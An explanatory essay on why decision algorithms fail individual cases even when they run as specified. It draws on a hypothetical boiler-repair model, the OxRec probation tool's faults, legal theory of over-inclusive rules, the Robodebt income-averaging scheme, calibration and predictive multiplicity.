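# Why algorithms that work as specified still fail in individual cases

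## What it means for an algorithm to work as specified

An algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning information into a result. Governments and companies use algorithms to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them: whether to grant a loan, whom to consider for a flat, how likely a suspect is to offend again. An algorithm can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a decision that none of the people responsible for it would defend. In machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data, researchers treat this as a problem of specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as the task of conveying to a system exactly what its designers want from it.

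In a hypothetical case, a city council owns nine thousand flats, and more boilers break down each day in January than its engineers can repair. The council wants the engineers to go first where the cold could do serious harm. It has no records of harm, but it has ten years of telephone logs, so it commissions a model to estimate the chance that a tenant will report the same fault again within a week, on the assumption that people in serious trouble ring back. Reports that score 40% or more go on the same-day list. A tenant of eighty-four who lives alone rings once, apologises for the bother, and scores 12%. She waits nine days for an engineer and never rings again, so the prediction was right, but anyone at the council who had read her report would have sent an engineer that afternoon.

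### Four layers

Apart from the boiler, everything worked. To say what went wrong, one has to keep four things apart.

The *purpose* is what the people responsible for a decision want it to achieve, which for the council is to prevent harm from cold. The *objective* is the quantity the builders set the algorithm to predict accurately, minimise or maximise, which here is repeat calls within a week. The *specification* sets this out in writing, along with which logs count as data, when two calls concern "the same fault", how bad each kind of error is and where the cut-off lies. The *running code* is the program on the council's server.

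In the tenant's case, the code matched the specification, and the specification captured repeat calls well enough, but repeat calls were an imperfect measure of harm. Such a difference between an algorithm's objective and its purpose is called a *misspecification*, and it remains even when the algorithm meets its objective perfectly.

Rudner and Toner use slightly different categories. Their "ideal specification" is close to the purpose, their "design specification" is the stand-in that the designer builds into the system, and their "revealed specification" is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. This scheme has no separate level for the code, so odd behaviour could come from a typing error or from a formula that the program carried out correctly. These problems need different remedies, because a programmer can fix a typing error alone, but replacing repeat calls with something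 better takes a decision by whoever is responsible for the repairs.

Purpose is the hardest layer to define. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book on fairness and machine learning, points out that decision makers often start without a clear goal, or with several that conflict. A council might care about harm, complaints in the local paper and overtime pay all at once. Calling an objective misspecified therefore assumes some agreement about what the decision was for.

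### From features to action

Most decision algorithms that use a trained model have the same parts in the same order. *Features* are the information about a case that the algorithm takes as input, such as the type of fault, the month and the number of times the tenant has rung in past years. The *target*, or label, is the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as whether there was a second call within seven days.

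In *training*, a program works through thousands of past cases in which both the features and the outcome are on file, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts. A *loss function* measures how bad each error is, and training reduces the total loss. (For systems that act over many steps, designers usually write a *reward function* instead, and training increases the reward.) One common loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 12% gives a loss of 0.12² = 0.0144 if the tenant does not ring back and 0.88² = 0.7744 if she does. The 84-year-old tenant spent nine days in the cold but did not ring back, so if the council trains the model again next year, her case will count as one of the more accurate forecasts.

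The trained model turns each new case into a *score*, often a probability. A *threshold* is the score at which one decision changes to another, and people usually choose it based on factors outside the model, such as the number of engineers on shift. The final step is the *action*, which here is either the same-day visit or the wait. In some systems the software triggers the action automatically, and in others an official looks at the score first.

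### Where the rule comes from

Some decision algorithms do not contain a model trained on outcomes. Barocas and colleagues distinguish systems by where each system's rule comes from, and this affects where to look for problems.

Some software applies an official rule that people wrote beforehand. Benefits offices use such programs, which involve no machine learning, to check eligibility. The rule's objective may not be written down anywhere, because the program contains only the rule and not the officials' reasons for it. Problems tend to arise when programmers translate the rule into code. The legal scholar Danielle Citron has described how programmers make errors in this translation and end up making policy themselves where the text is vague.

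Other systems imitate human judgement. A school that wants to automate essay marking can train a model with the objective of matching grades that teachers gave in the past. The model can often match them by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking whether the argument is coherent. Imitation also reproduces faults in the human judgements. Rudner and Toner cite a tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. It gave lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", because Amazon had hired fewer women. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

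A rule can also come from outcome data, as in the boiler case. Each feature then gets whatever weight best predicts the target, rather than one chosen by hand. Barocas and colleagues call this predictive optimisation and see some merit in it. They cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose hand-written rules put veterans ahead of households burdened by high rents, seldom with a stated reason. An explicit target would have forced those authorities to state their goal, but it would also have had to cover everything they cared about. The distinction between imitating human judgement and learning from outcomes blurs when no independent record of the outcome exists. Somebody then has to judge what counts as an instance of it, and the model reproduces that person's judgement.

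### Sorting the failures

When a decision looks wrong, the useful question is what would have had to be different for it to come out right.

| Failure | What would have changed the decision |
|---|---|
| Bug | Code that does what the specification says |
| Missing information | A relevant fact that the system had no way to take in |
| Ordinary prediction error | A correct forecast of the same target |
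| Rule that misfits the case | An exception for this case, with the rule left standing |
| Misspecified objective | A different objective |

Only a different objective would have got the tenant an engineer. Code without bugs would still have given her a 12% chance of ringing back. More data might have made matters worse, because if older tenants ring back less often, adding her age to the features would lower her score. A perfect model would have predicted zero, since she did not ring back. The same thing will happen to every tenant who suffers without ringing back.

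Small changes to the story illustrate the other failures. If the program drops every report from a tenant with an apostrophe in her surname, it has a bug. Bugs are a real possibility. Barocas and colleagues recount that, over twenty years, courts convicted hundreds of British postmasters of theft or fraud on evidence from flawed accounting software. It makes sense to check the code first, since nobody can judge an objective from the output of a program that computes something else.

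Suppose instead that a tenant with a score of 12% does ring back. If the scores are sound, about twelve in every hundred such tenants will, and none of those cases need involve a mistake. A better model might have predicted some of them. Others may be impossible for any model to predict; Barocas and colleagues give the example of crimes that people commit on the spur of the moment.

In cases of missing information, somebody knew the decisive fact but the system had no place to record it. In the chapter's example, an assessor visited a person to determine eligibility for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. Missing information overlaps with prediction error, since an extra feature often improves a forecast, but the practical difference is large because adding a field to a form is easy when the person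 is willing to fill it in.

A rule can fit a case badly even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose a council never sends a same-day engineer to a flat with an electric heater, and one such flat has also lost its electricity. The rule is sensible, but the reason for it doesn't apply to this flat, where the heater won't work. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive. The difference between this kind of misfit and misspecification is partly a matter of degree. If the misfits are scattered, the rule probably needs a way to allow exceptions, but if they all affect the same sort of person, the objective is more likely to be at fault.

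Rudner and Toner note that a designer who has bad intentions, or who does not care who gets hurt, can specify an objective perfectly. The resulting harm falls outside this classification because the problem is the designer's purpose.

### OxRec: a formula mistake and what lay behind it

Real systems rarely fail at only one layer. Researchers at the University of Oxford published the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) in 2016, and the three Dutch probation organisations began using it in 2018. Their staff advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people, and they applied the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), whose staff read the source code.

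A probation officer enters thirteen features, including age, sex, income, a neighbourhood score and drug misuse. Each answer moves a sum up or down: for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula converts the sum into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. The officer sees the result just before making a final judgement, which matched the tool's in 78% of cases. The inspectors could not establish how officers would have judged without it.

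The code had three faults, all present since 2018. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, so prisoners' risk came out too low and everyone else's too high. For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published model. It also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained. The swap cancelled this error, so these people got the right formula by accident, and their correct results did not prove that the code was correct. Nobody noticed the faults for seven years, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that there were too few software tests to catch them.

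Even with correct arithmetic, the tool would have had many other problems. Its weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers also use it on suspects who have not been convicted. The Dutch version defines eleven of the thirteen features differently from the original. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in Sweden, while the Dutch definition also counts volunteering and looking after one's children. On Dutch data, the tool was worse than before at separating people who reoffended from people who did not. The usual measure is the chance that someone who reoffended has a higher score than someone who did not, and this fell from 0.75 to 0.68, where 0.5 is equal to a coin toss.

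Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, disputes part of this. The NL Times (2026) quotes him as saying that the tool does not "rely" on older Swedish data, because the developers revised it for the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. According to the inspectors, the developers found that the tool overstated Dutch risks and multiplied everyone's prediction by the same constant. The inspectors have the stronger argument here, because multiplying by a constant corrects the general level of risk but leaves everyone in the same order, and the relative weight of a job or a drug habit still comes from the Swedish data.

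The Dutch version lacks two features of the original model. The developers left out migration background because using it could lead to discrimination. The tool instead adds 30.75% of that feature's weight to everyone's sum, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. The developers left out severe mental illness because the Dutch data had no record of it, so the tool runs as if nobody had such an illness. An officer assessing a man with psychosis has no field to record it, and the man's score comes out lower than it would in the original model. This is missing information as the table defines it, and the code is still working as specified.

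An algorithm's specification may also cover only part of the purpose it serves. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's reply to the inspectors, describes probation advice as informing the authorities about a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending and what it would take to prevent a new offence. OxRec addresses only the risk. Even with a perfect forecast, a judge would still have to work out whether treatment, or a ban on entering a certain area, would make any difference.

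It is hard to tell from the headline figure how much the faults mattered. The inspectors ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through the intended version and the Dutch one. For general reoffending, the risk category differed in about 21% of combinations, and was more often too low than too high. This is a share of combinations, some of which may describe hardly anyone, although the inspectors and the ministry both present it as a share of cases. It also combines the effects of the coding faults with those of the two absent features.

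The probation organisations corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused the tool on 12 February 2026, intending to bring it back after further repairs. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, nobody can find out whether the errors changed officers' advice, because that advice always rested on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

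## Why general rules give wrong answers in some cases

Lawyers and philosophers studied rules that don't fit particular cases long before anyone wrote software. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a detailed modern account in his book *Playing by the Rules* and summarised it in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). He describes a rule as a generalisation that somebody adopts for a reason and that people then follow even when the reason does not apply.

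One of his examples is a minimum driving age of sixteen. Its background justification, meaning the reason for having it, is that only responsible people should drive. The argument that such a rule will sometimes give wrong answers goes like this:

1. A rule applies to a class of cases, and some feature that officials can check marks out the class. Here the feature is age.
2. The reason for the rule concerns something other than that feature. Legislators care about crashes, and birthdays matter to them only as a sign of who will cause one.
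3. The feature and the reason go together often, but not always. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully, and some forty-year-olds do not.
4. Officials follow the rule even in the cases where feature and reason come apart.

Some decisions will therefore be wrong by the standard of the rule's own justification. The driving age is over-inclusive because it bars careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it doesn't bar reckless forty-year-olds.

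Redrafting a rule to match its reason exactly can make it harder to apply. The rule "only responsible people may drive" fits the reason for a driving age limit perfectly, but an examiner would have to judge how responsible each driver is. The age limit saves that work only because age is easier to check than responsibility, and it can give wrong answers because the two differ.

Exceptions help up to a point. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can add that guide dogs are welcome, but that exception is also a generalisation. It admits the rare guide dog that bites and still excludes a calm spaniel. Each further exception makes wrong answers rarer, but eliminating them would require a clause for every case, including cases that have not happened yet. The philosopher David Lyons argued that people who are allowed to make a rule as specific as they like at the moment of acting will do exactly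 what they would have done without one. Schauer agrees but thinks this is irrelevant, since the people who write rules are usually not the people who apply them.

Careless drafting is a different problem. An American statute once set a filing deadline of "before December 31". Some claimants filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Locke*, held them to the literal words. Anyone rereading the draft could have fixed this by adding "on or", but rereading can't fix an age limit in the same way, because people don't all become responsible at the same age. Judith Wagner DeCew, in a review of Schauer's book, notes that he does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A bad result is a reason to consider revising a rule, but keeping it may be right.

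Step 4 is a choice, though. Officials could treat the driving age as a rule of thumb and set it aside whenever a particular fifteen-year-old seemed safe. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. He calls a generalisation *entrenched* when officials follow it regardless, and on his account only entrenched generalisations are rules. Officials could also take a middle position, deciding each case on its merits but counting the value of having a rule as one of them. So the argument doesn't settle whether anyone should follow rules, but it does establish that whoever follows them as rules accepts some wrong answers in advance.

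### No vehicles in the park

The best-known test case in this literature is an imaginary legal rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. Hart, a British legal philosopher, proposed it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where somebody has to take responsibility for a decision that the words do not determine.

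The American lawyer Lon Fuller replied with a case from the supposedly settled core, which Schauer (2008) retells in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Some patriots want to put a military truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Everybody would call the truck a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the park should refuse it. Fuller inferred that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

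This seems too strong. A park keeper can see that the truck is a vehicle without knowing why the rule exists. Knowing the purpose would help him see that enforcing the rule is pointless here, since nobody is going to drive the truck. The problem with the truck is therefore that the rule is over-inclusive. Roller skates pose a different problem, because "vehicle" is vague about them, and the council could settle the matter by adding them to a list. The rule is also under-inclusive if the council wanted peace and quiet, since it doesn't ban brass bands.

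A more mechanical definition can make matters worse. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2024), a set of course notes, describes judges who review past cases and find that every vehicle so far was used on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If they take those features as the test, helicopters may land in the park and wheelchairs may not enter it. A programmer automating the park gate would need some such test, because the gate has to open or stay shut for every object that arrives, including those in Hart's penumbra. The programmer then takes on the responsibility Hart assigned to a judge, and exercises it before any case has come up, perhaps without noticing.

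### Aristotle's remedy

Aristotle reached much the same conclusion in the fourth century BC, in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore provides for most cases, knowing that the law will be wrong in the rest. Aristotle attributed these errors to the subject matter rather than to the law or the lawgiver, because human conduct varies too much for any general statement to fit all of it.

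Aristotle's remedy was *equity*, which corrects the law in cases where its generality makes it fail. Whoever decides such a case should do what the lawgiver would have done if present, and would have written into the law if he had thought of the case. Aristotle compared this to the flexible lead ruler of the masons of Lesbos, which bends to follow the outline of each stone.

Equity requires someone who looks at the individual case and knows what the lawgiver wanted. In the war memorial case, the lawgiver's purpose is easy to see. But an official who wanted to make an equitable exception to the American housing authorities' preference for veterans would usually have to guess what that preference was meant to achieve.

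Equity also tends to narrow rules more often than it extends them. As Schauer observes, a restaurant manager who admits a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends "no dogs" to bears and pigs. People whom a rule wrongly burdens can ask for an exception, but it is less clear who would ask on behalf of people whom an under-inclusive rule fails to protect.

### Why code is thin

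In *Rules*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston distinguishes between thick and thin rules. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, and its user has to adapt it to circumstances. A thin rule is a bare instruction that works as long as the world stays as predictable as its maker assumed. Thin rules work very well in textbook arithmetic. The difference has little to do with length, because an algorithm can run to many pages without allowing for unusual cases.

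A handbook for repair staff might follow the council's rule about flats with electric heaters with a caveat about power cuts and a story about a family who went through one. A dispatcher who had read it would probably know what to do about a tenant who has power but cannot afford to run the heater, although the handbook never mentions such a tenant.

In conventional software, the same rule is a single line that postpones the visit until tomorrow if the heater field contains "yes". The programmer can add a check for power cuts if she thinks of it and the form records them. But she cannot add "unless this would be absurd", because the computer has no operation that tests for absurdity. She can write the reason for the rule in a comment, but comments don't affect how the program runs.

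Schauer argues that American courts give legal rules presumptive force, meaning that a court applies a rule unless it finds a very strong reason not to. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the man he had killed, although the rules on wills entitled him to the money. To notice a case like that, a judge has to look beyond the rule each time, if only briefly, which Schauer calls "a peek". A program that applies a rule doesn't include this check unless its designers add a step where a person looks at the case.

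### The case for following the rule anyway

None of this makes case-by-case judgement better than rules. One traditional defence of rules is that they are predictable. A driver who sees a limit of 55 miles an hour knows what a police officer can fine her for, but if the law only told her to "drive safely", she would have to guess the officer's opinion. Schauer thinks people often overstate this advantage. It also depends on the rule being public, since applicants can't plan around a scoring formula they haven't seen.

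Rules also protect against favouritism and prejudice. Two people with the same recorded facts get the same answer, whichever official is on duty, and a claimant who argues well gains nothing over one who is too embarrassed to argue. But this equal treatment extends only to facts that the rule mentions. If the only question is whether a flat has a heater, two flats with heaters count as equal even when one has no power.

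Schauer puts more weight on errors. He asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases to one that makes ten. An official with the power to correct mistakes can end up making more of them. If a rule followed without exception produces six wrong decisions, an official who is allowed to depart from it might do so twelve times. Four of those departures correct mistakes, leaving two of the original six. In the other eight, a plausible story misleads her into making a new mistake, which brings the total to ten. Anyone who hears only about the four good decisions will think that the new power is working well. Schauer compares this to rolling a double six on the first throw and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

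The result could just as easily be the opposite. Schauer counts the harm of mistakes as well as their frequency, so six evictions may be worse than ten late repairs. He also says the comparison depends on the officials, the country and the period, and has no general answer. He claims only that nobody may assume, without evidence, that officials free to depart from a rule will get better results than they would by following it.

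The legal philosopher Michael Moore starts from the single case and asks whether a judge may morally be the instrument of an unjust result. Schauer replies that judges make many decisions, and that the procedure with the best overall record need not be the one that aims at the best decision every time. This is a good argument about how to design a procedure, but it gives much less reason to leave a mistake uncorrected when somebody has established that it is a mistake and can fix it without affecting other cases.

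Schauer separates the question of who has the right to change a rule from the question of who would judge best. The American constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might conclude, perhaps correctly, that thirty-five would be a better sign of maturity, but it would still have no authority to apply the higher age. Similarly, if a statute sets how a department must calculate a benefit, the department has no authority to switch to a quicker method.

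### What rules cost

The economic case for rules depends on how often people use them. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules with standards such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which get their precise content only when someone judges conduct afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, but standards typically cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later applies them.

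Those two differences imply a break-even point. If a rule costs £450,000 more to write than a standard and saves £45 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 10,000 cases. A speed limit easily passes that point because it governs millions of journeys, but a rule for a situation that arises twice in ten years probably does not. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law wants when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which is a more precise version of the argument from predictability.

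He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have two conditions or two hundred, and a simple one will usually give the wrong result in more cases. So although any rule is somewhat over-inclusive, much of the over-inclusion comes from a decision to keep the rule simple.

Computers change these sums because, once a program exists, applying its rule to one more case costs almost nothing. This favours rules over standards, especially crude rules whose few inputs are already in a database. The break-even calculation above leaves out the cost of wrong decisions. An organisation that also leaves it out will find a crude rule cheap as long as other people bear that cost.

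### Robodebt

An Australian government scheme that the public came to call Robodebt shows how large those mistakes can become. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits, going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. The scheme compared the incomes that people had reported with data from the tax office, according to The New Daily (2023). Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme worked from earnings over a longer period. It spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*.

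Consider a woman who earns A$26,000 in the first thirteen fortnights of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other thirteen. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. The yearly total is right and every single fortnight is wrong. To see how this produces a debt, suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

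| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Correct benefit | Averaged income | Benefit according to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$200 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$200 |

She claims only while she is out of work, and correctly receives 13 × A$600 = A$7,800. Under the averaged figures, she would be entitled to 13 × A$200 = A$2,600 for the same period, so she appears to owe A$5,200.

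Averaging also understates her income while she is working, but the errors do not cancel. Even if the department credited her with A$200 for each of those fortnights, she would still have a debt of A$2,600. Her benefit reaches zero at an income of A$1,400, so anything she earns above that while she has a job does not affect her benefit. Averaging moves some of that money into fortnights in which it reduces her benefit.

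Income averaging is exactly right for somebody who earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, but the typical benefit recipient does not have steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who reported to the official inquiry, points out that earnings are unlikely to be stable for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The department therefore applied the method to the people for whom it was least reliable.

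The law already tied each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's income, and a computer could have applied that rule to fortnightly payslips. The department replaced it with averaging, a cheaper and much less accurate rule, without the authority to do so. The resulting errors were therefore not an ordinary consequence of having rules. The royal commission, a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, found the proposed use of averaging "inconsistent with social security legislation", as LSJ, an Australian law journal, quotes its report. None of the defences of rules covers this substitution, because people could predict averaging only if they knew about it, and it treated them equally by ignoring when they had worked.

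An average could have been a reasonable basis for asking someone for payslips, but the scheme left recipients to respond to its letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department had "vulnerability indicators" that were supposed to exclude some of them or get them more help, but staff applied these inconsistently, and they often lapsed from people's files.

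Published figures for the scale of the scheme differ, partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

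Criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. LSJ reports refunds of more than A$720 million on about 430,000 debts, and compensation of almost A$112 million. The New Daily values the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which probably includes cancelled debts that nobody had yet paid. The government had originally expected to collect more than A$1 billion.

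In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred several officials for civil or criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Long before that, some recipients had taken their cases to a tribunal and won, but the department kept using income averaging for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running.

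## Accurate on average, wrong about a person

Robodebt averaged one person's income over many fortnights, and a risk score similarly averages across many people. If a man scores 20% for reoffending, about one in five people with the same recorded features can be expected to reoffend. The score can be accurate for that group even when a decision based on it is wrong about him.

Risk scores are *calibrated* if the share of people with a given score who reoffend matches that score. If 1,000 people all have a calibrated score of 20%, 200 of them will reoffend and 800 will not. A court will be wrong 800 times if it detains them all to prevent crime, and 200 times if it releases them all. The tool predicted these numbers, so neither total is evidence against it.

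If every error counts the same, the court should release everyone. Detention stops one offender for every four harmless people detained, so it makes sense only if one offence is more than four times as bad as one needless detention. Anyone who sets the threshold at 20% accepts that ratio, perhaps without calculating it.

The legal scholar Bell (2021) makes a similar point about government agencies in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*. Experts can report that people with a certain combination of attributes generally warrant a certain treatment, but they cannot claim that the algorithm has established this for any particular person. Bell imagines a computer whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. That figure is a good basis for predicting its colour next week. But if somebody was looking at the screen at 9:33 last night, it would be odd to rely on the figure to settle what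 colour it was then, because the figure can't show when the screen wasn't blue.

Calibration is also weaker than it sounds, because a tool that ignored every feature and gave everyone the average rate would be calibrated too. The 1,000 people might consist of 500 with a 38% chance of reoffending and 500 with a 2% chance. That still makes 190 + 10 = 200 reoffenders, so the score of 20% is calibrated, although it is far too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

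### What more information would change

Suppose the court finds a feature that separates those two halves, such as whether a person has completed drug treatment. It can then detain only the 500 people with a 38% risk. Needless detentions fall from 800 to 310, but the people it releases commit 10 offences.

Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if better information or a better model would remove it. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) describe several ways a model can fit some people badly, most of which involve epistemic uncertainty. A rare medical condition may appear only once in the training data. A model may be too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The data may come from a different population, as with OxRec, a Dutch probation tool built on data from Swedish prisoners. Or the decisive fact may be missing,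 such as the psychosis that OxRec has no field for. Lenders have the same difficulty with people with thin credit files, meaning little recorded borrowing.

The rest of the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning no information available at the time of the forecast would remove it. How well a student does at university depends partly on whom she befriends there and whether she takes a part-time job, and neither has happened when she applies. If the 38% in the court's example is entirely aleatoric, no tool could produce fewer than 310 needless detentions under that policy.

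A score of 20% looks the same whichever kind of uncertainty produced it, but the two kinds require different responses. Somebody should ask for a missing document if it could lower the score to 2%. But if no further information could change the score, the court has to decide whether a 20% chance justifies locking a person up.

### Which group does a person belong to?

More information also raises a difficulty that philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the groups have different rates. Here are some invented figures for a man of twenty-three with a steady job:

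| Group | People on file | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 12,000 | 35% |
| People with a steady job | 30,000 | 12% |
| Men under 25 with a steady job | 4,000 | 20% |
| Men under 25 with a steady job and one theft conviction, living with their parents | 9 | 33% |

All four rates are correct, and he belongs to all four groups. The narrowest group is defined by the most facts about him, but it contains only nine people, three of whom reoffended. With one fewer reoffender, the rate would be 22%, and with one more, it would be 44%. Narrowing the group further leaves only the man himself, whose rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until afterwards.

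Models handle this by using data from larger groups, for example by assuming that a steady job lowers everyone's risk in roughly the same way. That assumption may be reasonable, but developers choose it, just as they choose which features to include. The man gets the 35% estimate for men under 25 if they leave out employment, and 20% if they include it. Both tools can be calibrated. Calling either number *his* risk, as though it were a fact about him like his height, hides the choice of group that produced it.

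### Equally good models that disagree

Even with the features and data fixed, developers can usually train many models that perform about equally well. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where such models give the same person different answers. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the problem this creates when one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would approve. (A Rashomon set is a set of near-equal models, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one crime.)

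Two models' error rates limit how often they can disagree. Suppose each makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and is 90% accurate, so each is wrong about 100. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They can therefore disagree about anywhere from zero people, if they are wrong about the same 100, to 200 people, or 20%, if their errors don't overlap. In general, if the best model has an error rate of *e* and a rival's error rate is at most *ε* higher, they can disagree on at most 2*e* + *ε* of the cases.

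Marx and colleagues construct a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. Four models each get 75 people right, and each is wrong about a different 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people. Each person gets a correct prediction from three models and an incorrect one from the fourth, so whether that person's prediction is right depends on which model the developers keep.

The researchers tested this on eight American datasets on rearrest and missed court dates. For each, they found the most accurate linear model, which adds up weighted features, and then searched for alternatives whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The best model there was wrong about a third of the time. Switching to a single alternative changed the prediction for 17% of people,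 and 44% of people had a different prediction under at least one alternative. Across the eight datasets, the share of people whose prediction changed under at least one alternative ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent offences, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

The figures of 17% and 44% are worst cases, because the search looked for models that disagree. When Marx and colleagues instead compared 1,100 models trained by a standard method, the figures were only 7% and 10%. A developer who tries a few variations can therefore miss most of the problem. In one experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), however, a small set of models gave estimates close to those from about two million. The paper recommends varying both the training data and the models' settings.

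A study of prisons in Catalonia seems at first to contradict the American results. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff there have used since 2009, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, although the models weighted the features quite differently. All 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70% of people.

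But that leaves about 30% whose answer depended on the model, which is well within the range that Marx and colleagues found. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, whereas the American 17% comes from the competing model whose predictions differed most. The Catalan models also had to meet extra conditions, such as similar error rates across groups. Singh and Castillo suggest these conditions may have ruled out some of the models that differed more. So multiplicity need not affect most people, but it affected a large minority in both studies.

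Medical models can disagree because of even smaller differences. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 image-recognition models in batches of 50. Within a batch, the models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The models disagreed on 1.2% of images in one batch that classified blood cells, and on 50% in another that read breast ultrasound scans. Sometimes all 50 models in a batch gave an image the same wrong diagnosis, so agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct.

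Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. Compared with single models of the same type, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed from 17% to 31%, although the existing RisCanvi model missed 84%. They defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. That principle suits decisions about punishment better than cancer scans, where a risk score that is too low may be the most dangerous error.

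### A month's difference

Two models can disagree about someone merely because one gives her 49% and the other 51%, when the threshold is 50%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose scores differ by more than a chosen amount between good models. In the Catalan study, disagreement was concentrated among people close to the threshold. For them, small differences in the facts can matter as much as the choice of model.

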